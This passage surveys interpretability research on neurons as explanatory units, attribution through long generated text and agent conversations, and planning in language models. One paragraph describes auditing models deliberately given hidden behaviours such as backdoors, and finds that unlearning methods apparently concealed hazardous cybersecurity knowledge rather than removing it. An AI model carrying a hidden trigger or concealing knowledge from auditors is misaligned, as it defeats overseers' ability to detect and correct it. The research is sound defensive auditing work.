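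Inserting learned features into a model can also make its predictions much less accurate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer dictionaries are better, but a circuit requires them at many layers at once.

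Perhaps the most basic doubt is whether a direction stands for a concept at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and made the model do four different tasks by applying that vector at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, produced an unrelated one. He trained these vectors to show that such cases exist, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are in ordinary text.

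### The case for neurons

Neurons may have seemed to be poor units of explanation partly because earlier studies measured them in the wrong place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of dictionary features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. Using the activations of the neurons themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with the dictionary features.

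Their main test was verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should give "like" a higher probability than "likes". The researchers ranked the neurons by influence, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. They also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, using a version of the same Llama model. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

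Cammarata makes a much broader claim. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its pattern or subtract it, and he counts these two cases, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, although many of these also have minor, related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

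He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons growing the way branches do. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron did two unrelated jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. He also trained versions of InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, without making the model larger or changing the training data. He says that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

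Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or three depends on how strong an activation must be to count. He advises against reading too much into a single score.

In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on every forward pass, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

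They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The comparison was with random text, though, which is rather easy to tell apart from, say, passages about Colorado. A stricter test replaced the neuron's real activations in the model with token-by-token predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

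Other researchers have studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The link is the neuron's output, the name John, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

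This evidence concerns the MLPs. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, reading neurons will not be enough to explain attention, because attention heads compute their scores from the residual stream. Researchers might still need dictionaries there, or would have to trace each score back to the neurons that contributed to it.

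### How far the evidence goes

Some prominent researchers were unimpressed by the October essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata himself acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

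How useful neurons are for explanation could depend on whether understanding each one is enough to understand what they do together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. Cammarata's results suggest that newer architectures are easier to interpret, so this finding may not apply to language models.

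An explanation in terms of neurons would also have to cover a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss as Tigges and colleagues. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At that rate, the largest model would use about 860 million neuron activations to write a 3,000-token program.

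Nobody would need to read all of those to explain one symbol. The circuit for verb agreement had only about 200 neurons because it explained one choice between two words rather than everything the model was doing. Still, given the total, "sparse" is a relative term here. The Goodfire result also looks less striking for the whole model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%.

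In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that some of the apparent order came from how the models assign tokens to experts. If an expert receives only certain kinds of tokens, its neurons will look selective for those tokens. This may not apply to the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

How readable a neuron seems also depends on the texts used to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by its predictions in new situations, and suggests testing with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The last category matters for long outputs such as the temperature program, which defines its own names and conventions as it goes. By line 180, the meaning of `i` depends on the preceding lines, so a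 neuron's usual meaning in web text may be a poor guide to its role there.

The Transluce study has a similar limit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their main test relies on pairs of templated sentences, while real text is messy, and that researchers may lack the hypotheses needed to construct such pairs for many interesting behaviours. They got the same findings when they chose neurons without using pairs, but the task was still to pick the right verb form. Going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital is more complex, but it also ends in a single answer. Neither result shows that a few hundred neurons could explain the design of a program.

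### Neurons as detectors, steering tools and audit aids

Neurons may be useful before anyone settles these questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested them on practical safety tasks in open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words that their outputs promote. This required no further training, whereas dictionaries and most other tools for these tasks have to be trained first.

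The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has such examples would normally be better off with a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has labelled any data. Adding a neuron's output pattern to the model's activations steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

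The audits compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These audits had the unmodified model for comparison, but someone investigating an ordinary bug like the one on line 180 has no earlier version of the model that differs only in whatever caused the bug.

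### What better units would change for long outputs

If the case for neurons holds up, explaining a single token will take less work and be more direct. Researchers could study a new model as soon as they had its weights, without training a transcoder first, and the graph would have no error nodes for the MLPs. They would probably still leave out weak activations to keep the graph readable, but they could check later whether those activations mattered, which they can't do for anything a transcoder failed to capture.

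Better units would help most with a question like why the model wrote `<=` on line 180. Suppose researchers found a neuron active at that point that clearly promotes `<=` in loop conditions, and showed that switching it off made the model write `<` instead. They would know more about the 1,800th forward pass, which produced that token, than they are likely to learn from today's graphs. But they would still not know why the program had a manual counter or loaded the whole file first, because the model made those choices in earlier passes.

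## Tracing influence through text the model has already written

Explaining a line that depends on such earlier choices requires tracing influence back through the text, piece by piece, to the user's request. Span attribution methods do this by attributing a stretch of output to earlier tokens, sentences or conversation turns. They don't use features or transcoders, and the faster ones can handle thousands of tokens in seconds.

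### Why explanations of single tokens do not add up

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, then

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

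Although this sum is exact, explaining each of its 3,000 terms separately would not explain the whole temperature program, because every term takes the earlier tokens as given. Suppose the user had also asked for the number of the first reading in each period, and the model chose a manual counter for that reason, writing `i = 0` a few lines above the error. By line 180 the counter is already in the text, so the model would probably write `while i` even if it could no longer see the user's instruction.

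An explanation of the `i` on line 180, or on any later line that uses the counter, would therefore give most of the credit to `i = 0` and almost none to the instruction. The instruction would get substantial credit only at the token where the counter first appeared, which is one term in 3,000. Added together, the explanations would mostly show that later parts of the program depend on earlier parts.

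The instruction influences line 180 directly if attention heads at that line attend to it, and indirectly if it shaped earlier text that the line draws on. In the indirect case, the instruction may have changed which tokens the model wrote, or the activations at those tokens' positions, which later passes also use. For example, the symbol `i` looks the same in any program, but the residual stream at its position could carry information about why this program has a counter.

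Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much of the credit for an answer goes to intermediate text. They gave the open model Qwen3 8B a task that required finding several linked facts in a long text, and had it answer either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%, while the share of key prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. This pilot study used a single example, but the effect is what one would expect from the way the model writes.

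### Two questions about a missing instruction

To test whether a piece of text mattered, researchers often mask it by replacing its tokens with a marker that carries no information. They can then ask how probable the original response would have been without it. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, define the score of a response as

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers whichever tokens they want to explain. The effect of masking is

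ΔF = F(x₁; y) − F(x₀; y)

where x₁ is the original prompt and x₀ is the masked one. The response stays the same in both runs. If ΔF is 2, the chosen tokens were about 7.4 times as probable (e²) with the masked text as without it.

The answer depends largely on which tokens the score covers. If it covers only line 180, masking the request for reading numbers will probably change little, because `i = 0` is still there. Keeping the text fixed blocks any influence that worked by changing what the model wrote, and leaves only the influence that passes through activations. If the score covers the whole program, it includes the token where the counter first appeared, so it captures the instruction's effect there. But line 180 then accounts for only a few terms among thousands, so the score hardly explains the error.

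A fall in the probability of the original program doesn't show what the model would have written instead, or whether the replacement would behave differently. Without the instruction, the model might have written `for reading in readings:`, which would have avoided the error. Masking the word "readings" in the request might lower the probability simply because the model would then name the list `temps`. Finding out what the model would write requires resampling, which means having it write again many times from a chosen point.

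People who ask why a program has a bug often want to know what would have prevented it, which is closer to this second question. Span attribution mostly addresses the first, partly because that takes much less compute. A model can score a fixed program in one forward pass over the whole text, since all the tokens are already known, but it needs thousands of passes to write a new one.

### Following the influence backwards

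Pan and colleagues propose FlashTrace, a method that divides the text into the prompt, the output to be explained and whatever the model wrote in between. It first attributes the output to everything before it, then does the same for the important parts of the intermediate text. For the error in the temperature program, the output could be line 180 and the intermediate text the 179 lines before it.

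In the first step, FlashTrace estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the output. If y is the residual stream at a position and z is what an attention head added to it from an earlier token, the importance of z is

max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values in a list. If y is (3, 1) and z is (2, 0), removing z shrinks the total from 4 to 2, so z has an importance of 2.

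Calculating this separately for every token in a long output would be slow. FlashTrace instead adds up the streams of all the output tokens and treats them as a single target. This saves a great deal of work because the pattern v(j) that a head carries from token j is the same for every token that receives it. Only the attention weight α(i,j) differs from one receiver i to another, so the contribution of token j to the whole output is

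v(j) × Σᵢ α(i,j)

The program computes the pattern once for each source token and multiplies it by the summed weights.

The second step takes the intermediate text as the new target, with each token weighted by the importance it received in the first step. If `i = 0` was important for line 180, this step gives a large weight to whatever contributed to `i = 0`. Further steps can repeat the procedure. The final scores for the prompt are

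w = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

where w₀ holds the prompt's scores from the first step, w₁ those from the second, and so on. ρ₀ is the share of importance that went to intermediate text in the first step, and ρ₁ the share in the second. Suppose the first step assigns 4% of the importance of line 180 to the request and 96% to earlier lines. If the second step assigns 35% of those lines' importance to the request, the request's total is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.35, or about 38%.

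For an output of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method, Information Flow Routes, took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also tested whether FlashTrace found the right text. In one task, the model had to follow a value through a chain of assignments, such as X2 = X1, scattered through irrelevant text. With ten links in the chain, 51% of the relevant tokens were in the top tenth of FlashTrace's ranking, compared with 17% for the best competing method.

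They also tested FlashTrace on code, using solutions that Qwen3 8B wrote to exercises from a set of 133 Python problems. FlashTrace attributed each solution to the request and the existing code. To check the rankings, the researchers masked the prompt from the highest-ranked tokens down and recorded how much of the response's probability remained on average. A low score means the ranking put the influential tokens first. FlashTrace scored 0.013, while Information Flow Routes scored about 0.71 whether it explained only the last line or averaged over separate tokens. Treating the code as one target seems to matter a lot, at least for short programs.

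The evidence for recursion is weaker. It made little difference in Pan and colleagues' own comparison on questions that require several steps of reasoning, although they write that the second step significantly improves the results. The masking score was 0.127 without recursion and 0.128 with one recursive step, and it rose slightly with further steps. A related measure, which also checks the sizes of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Recursion did move importance from the reasoning to the prompt, but it apparently had little effect on which prompt tokens ranked highest.

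Treating a span as a single target also loses some accuracy. A version that traced every reasoning token separately scored 0.116, about 10% better than FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) had already proposed following influence between generated pieces of text. Its graphs share a name with Anthropic's, but their nodes are pieces of text rather than features. The influences on each generated piece add up to 1, and the method combines them along paths back to the prompt. This made existing attribution methods up to 40% more faithful on average. Pan and colleagues point out that the method works with whole sentences and takes a lot of computation on long texts.

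### Adding up every path

A few recursive steps may still miss influence that spreads across many weak paths. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, include all of them. Their method, VTRACE, first builds a table W of the direct influence of every token on every later one, based on how far what attention brings from the earlier token points in the same direction as the total update at the later one. After rescaling W so that its largest entry is about 1, they compute

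R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

This is the same sum over paths of every length that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune attribution graphs, but with tokens in place of features and with γ setting the weight given to longer paths. The sum always has a finite number of terms, because text can influence only what comes after it.

Suppose γ is 1 and the instruction about reading numbers has a direct influence of 0.02 on line 180. The instruction also has an influence of 0.5 on `i = 0`, which has an influence of 0.6 on line 180. The indirect path contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total is 0.32, almost all of it indirect.

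Yuan and colleagues designed VTRACE for models that answer questions about images, where the sources include image patches as well as words. In one example, the important evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches, and following only the strongest path moved it up to 51st. Including all paths raised it to second, because many intermediate words, such as "wearing" and "badge", each carried a little of its influence.

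Indirect paths also mattered across their six benchmarks. Removing these paths worsened the masking score for images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273. This effect was far larger than the one Pan and colleagues found for recursion, but the models, tasks and measures of direct influence all differed. Neither result settles how much indirect paths would add for a 3,000-token program. Computing power should not be an obstacle to testing this, at least for a model of this size, since VTRACE needed 31 gigabytes of memory for a text of about that length.

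### Text that made the response less likely

FlashTrace and VTRACE both set negative contributions to zero, which discards some useful information. For example, a user's request for simple, idiomatic Python might make a manual counter less probable, but the model might still write one. Someone investigating the error would want to know that the instruction made a counter less probable, but not by enough to stop the model from writing one.

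DeltaTrace gives each token a positive or negative score, and the scores add up exactly to ΔF. The method runs the model on the original and the masked prompt, then works backwards through the network, dividing the difference in the output among the inputs of each operation. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of a function at one point, which predicts only small changes accurately. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two observed points. If an activation went from a₀ to a₁ and the result from h₀ to h₁, that slope is

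(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

and multiplying it by the change in the activation gives exactly the change in the result.

In attention, two things can change at once, the weight on a token and the information that the token supplies. Suppose masking an instruction changes the weight P from 0.4 to 0.2 and the supplied value V from 4 to 1. The contribution then falls from 1.6 to 0.2. DeltaTrace divides the difference of 1.4 by using the average of each quantity:

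average P × change in V = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

change in P × average V = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5

It can therefore credit text for redirecting attention. FlashTrace can't, because it treats the attention weights as fixed, as the original attribution graphs did.

Liang and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 8B, using examples released by Pan and colleagues. Six of the tasks were needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide key facts in irrelevant text. On these, the share of relevant tokens ranked in the top tenth was 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points higher for DeltaTrace. The gain was largest when the model had to find two values, with the share rising from 53.5% to 77.8%. With eight values, DeltaTrace's share was only 25.2%, perhaps partly because the top tenth of a short text has little room for eight sentences.

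DeltaTrace also had the best masking scores on 10 of 13 tasks, including mathematics problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349 (lower is better). This is less surprising given that DeltaTrace explains the effect of masking the prompt while keeping the response fixed, which is almost what the test measures. FlashTrace scored best on the three tasks in which the model had to look up several different keys. On those tasks, DeltaTrace found more of the sentences that contained the answers, but masking its top-ranked tokens reduced the response's probability less. Evidently, the text a person would mark as evidence can differ from the text on which the response's probability depends.

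The rankings also depend on details of the test. Liang and colleagues repeated the chain-of-assignments task but ranked only tokens in the passage itself and allowed more of them for longer chains. Information Flow Routes found 79% of the relevant tokens on average and FlashTrace 77%, so the large advantage Pan and colleagues had reported was gone. DeltaTrace found 88%.

### Tracing a conversation turn by turn

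Many long outputs come from agents, which are models that alternate between writing, calling tools and reading the results. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gave most of the credit to the preceding message, a tool's confirmation that the booking had been cancelled, which contained nothing about insurance. The claim was actually based on an earlier turn, where the agent had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record. Tang and colleagues call this loss of the original source "provenance collapse".

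Their method, Tokengeist, can use any existing attribution method to score the sentences before a claim. It gives each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, keeps up to three turns, and then explains each of those in the same way. The search stops at messages from the user or the system, which the model didn't write. If it reaches a tool result, it follows a fixed link to the turn where the agent made the call and continues from there.

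The method was tested on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, many of them from TauBench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. With the two strongest attention-based scorers, the share of original sources found on TauBench rose from 18% to 87%. Distance alone doesn't explain why ordinary attribution fails. Among sources at most four turns away, ordinary attention scores found 59% of those that fed directly into the claim, but only 21% of those two or three steps removed.

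However, much of this success didn't require access to the inside of a model. Tang and colleagues tried a scorer that only compares the meaning of sentences, using a small separate text-comparison model. With recursion, the share of sources this scorer found on TauBench rose from 39.8% to 76.5%. But it scored only 14.7 out of 100 at finding the links between turns, compared with 52.5 for average attention. Another scorer, ContextCite, hides different sets of sentences and measures how the probability of the claim changes. It scored 48.6, almost as high as attention, though each use took 64 forward passes.

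Even the attention-based results on TauBench provide little evidence about how the agent worked. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, but Tang and colleagues measured attention in smaller open models processing the transcripts. The results were similar when two of these models rewrote the agent's turns and then explained their own text. Language models also produced the reference answers, with some human checking, so the benchmark measures agreement with a careful reading of the transcript. Such agreement may well be enough for someone checking whether a refund was justified.

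Tokengeist would be of limited use for the temperature program, because the model wrote all 300 lines in a single turn. It could trace the program back to the request, but not line 180 back to `i = 0`. Tang and colleagues leave smaller units to future work, since it isn't clear what recursion should mean for fragments within a single generation. Lines or functions might be natural units for code, but the graph would have many more nodes, and their scores would be harder to compare.

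### When text has no fixed order of writing

All these methods rely on the model writing from left to right. A diffusion language model, which fills in a text over repeated steps, could write line 180 before line 20. Influence then follows the order of the steps, so an explanation has to specify when a piece of text mattered as well as where it appears.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026) write in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* that little earlier work had addressed attribution for diffusion language models. Their method takes one layer at one generation step and measures the log-probability the model assigns to the tokens it has already filled in. It compares the layer's activations with and without the prompt, then divides the difference in log-probability among the token positions. Repeating this across layers and steps shows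 how each token's influence develops. Researchers can also use a fixed target text in place of the filled-in tokens, which makes steps easier to compare.

They applied it to a small model adapted from GPT-2 whose task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered "yes" too often. The attributions did not support one possible explanation, that the two answers drew on the prompt at different depths in the network, since the attributions for both answers centred just above the seventh of 24 layers. The model's confidence was high from the first step for "yes" but barely above one half for "no".

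Aswal and Hudelot present the method as a first check that uses few resources, for researchers to run before they try interventions. It has not yet been tested on anything like a 300-line program, where the number of layers and steps would add to what a reader has to take in.

### From influential text to the computation

Identifying which text mattered does not explain how the model used it. Suppose FlashTrace ranked line 95, with its correct `<=`, as the most important source for line 180. The model might have copied the symbol, or it might have inferred from line 95 that ranges in this program include their last item. Both explanations fit the same scores but suggest different fixes. Pan and colleagues also caution that their scores measure how much information reaches the output and do not directly measure causal effect, so they check the scores with masking.

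Circuits would describe the computation, but Wu and Barez note in their work on query circuits that methods for finding them are confined to single-token outputs. Many automatic methods also ignore where in the text a component acts. They score each connection between components at every position, add up the scores and keep the connections with the highest totals. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this fails. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters a great deal at both. A connection with a tiny effect at many positions can also outrank one that is decisive at a single position.

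Researchers tested how much scores cancelling out affected the top 1% of connections in GPT-2 small on a task about choosing the right name. Preventing this cancellation changed about 17% of the list, while lists made from different samples of the data differed by only 4%. The researchers' own method scores connections separately at each position and includes those that run between positions through attention. On a task about completing dates, it found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the usual kind, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

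Comparing positions across prompts is harder when the prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues address this by labelling stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply these labels, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those based on human labels. But the same roles must appear in the same order in every example, and the tasks all ended in a short answer. Longer outputs may not share a fixed order. For example, two programs that solve the same problem may load the data, define functions and handle errors in different orders.

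Pan and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of method, using FlashTrace to find the important regions of a text and then analysing features and circuits only there. For line 180, this might reduce 1,800 tokens to a few lines, closer to the hundred or so tokens that attribution graphs could handle in 2025. The researcher would still have to run the model on the full text, because removing the other lines could change the computation. If the influence were spread thinly over most of the program, there would be no small region to analyse.

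## Choices that shape many later tokens

A long output would be much easier to explain if a few choices determined most of it. For example, once the temperature program has a list of readings and a manual counter, much of the later code follows almost automatically. Someone who could explain those two choices might not need to explain most of the other tokens. Researchers have looked for such choices inside the model, before it writes the text they affect. They have also looked for them in the text itself, by having the model generate it again.

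### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had a rhyme active when it began a line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" contained important features on the line break between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

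The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", they promoted features for comparisons, so the model was apparently building a sentence that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". Steering worked only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. This shows that such features can control a line, but it doesn't show how often they do so without intervention. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

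### Planning in other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word. A model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and this might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This would be only forward planning, because the model would write the "is" in between whatever the capital was. Backward planning matters more for explaining long outputs, because it lets one choice explain many tokens.

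The study found a simple case of planning in Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the version with 14 billion parameters did this reliably, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In this case, the model plans only one word ahead. When the Qwen3 models completed couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme, but the new words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

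In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at a single token near the end of the first line. Then they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the remaining words led to the intended rhyme more often than chance, the model had prepared for it. All the models passed this test without steering, and steered lines generally did about as well.

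The two studies may disagree partly because they tested backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could suggest the rhyme. The other study left the steering on, which may have hidden a weaker contribution from the second line itself. The planning seems to be limited and quite local, as in writing "sun and" before "rain". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four examples, and they usually mattered only near the end of the line.

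Where a plan is stored also differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. In the largest models of three families, the probes could do this at the line break. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use.

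Ma and Rui also tried their probes on ordinary text, but the probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. This suggests that models do not usually store exact words far in advance in a form that simple probes can read. It doesn't rule out broader plans, such as the topic of the next paragraph.

### Planning in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in short Python programs. To pass their test, a feature must promote a token that the model will write later, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 60 programming exercises that it could solve.

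One exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote the name of the list, then a comma, then a rule ending in that number. When it wrote the comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that came eight tokens later. With this feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it left out the sorting rule and failed the exercise.

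Another exercise involved the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on). The model normally used a direct formula, but suppressing features for a "2" in that formula made it write a recursive function instead. This is closer to a design choice. However, the earliest of these features was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the request. A plan for a formula seems unlikely to exist there already, so the suppression may have worked in some other way.

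Even in these short programs, the model switched between planning ahead and choosing tokens without a plan, sometimes from one token to the next. When it completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had planned the rhyme.

Their test would often give no result for the temperature program. If the later token already appears in the text, they record the case as "can't say", because the feature may only reflect the earlier occurrence. By line 180, `<=`, `i`, `readings` and nearly everything else the model might plan to write have already appeared. The decision to load the whole file first poses a different problem, because no single token represents it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests tracing broader actions, such as refusing a request, by first finding a direction in the activations that represents the action, but few researchers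 have tried this.

### What the prompt already reveals

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict properties of the whole response rather than particular tokens. These properties included its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story and whether an answer would be correct. The probes did better than chance on all six properties tested, and predicted length much better than the models could when asked. For the story's animal and the correctness of answers, probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

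These results don't show that the model had made a plan. A request for a detailed essay usually gets a longer response than a yes-or-no question, so a probe might only be recognising the kind of request. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measured how well the correctness of an attempt can be predicted without reading the attempt. AUROC, the score used, is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct attempt above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the text of each attempt scored 0.873 on 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first few tokens of an attempt. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 across all problems but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

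If a user runs the same request many times, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same every time. Suppose 70 of 100 runs write a program that loads the temperature file all at once, and 30 write one that reads it line by line. Those activations may contain the odds, but not which kind of program a particular run will produce. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, so each prompt had only one response. In ordinary use, random sampling settles some choices along the way, so researchers have to look for the points in the text where the odds change.

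### Finding decisive sentences by resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, searched for such points in reasoning traces, the text that some models write before giving an answer. To measure the importance of one sentence, they follow four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model write 100 continuations, each with its own replacement sentence and final answer.
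2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and have the model write another 100 continuations.
3. From the first set, discard any continuation whose replacement means roughly the same as the original sentence. A separate text-comparison model judges this.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two sets.

If P is the distribution of answers with a different sentence and Q is the distribution with the original, the importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

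D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

where the sum covers all the answers. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a problem has two likely answers, 19 and 20. With the original sentence in place, 80% of continuations end in 19. Without it, 40 of the 100 continuations begin by restating the same idea, so the researchers discard them. Of the other 60, 18 end in 19 and 42 in 20, which is 30% and 70%. The importance is

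0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58

The discarding step has a large effect on the importance. If 32 of the 40 discarded continuations had ended in 19, the full set would have split evenly between the answers, and the importance would have been only 0.22.

The researchers applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait", generally mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

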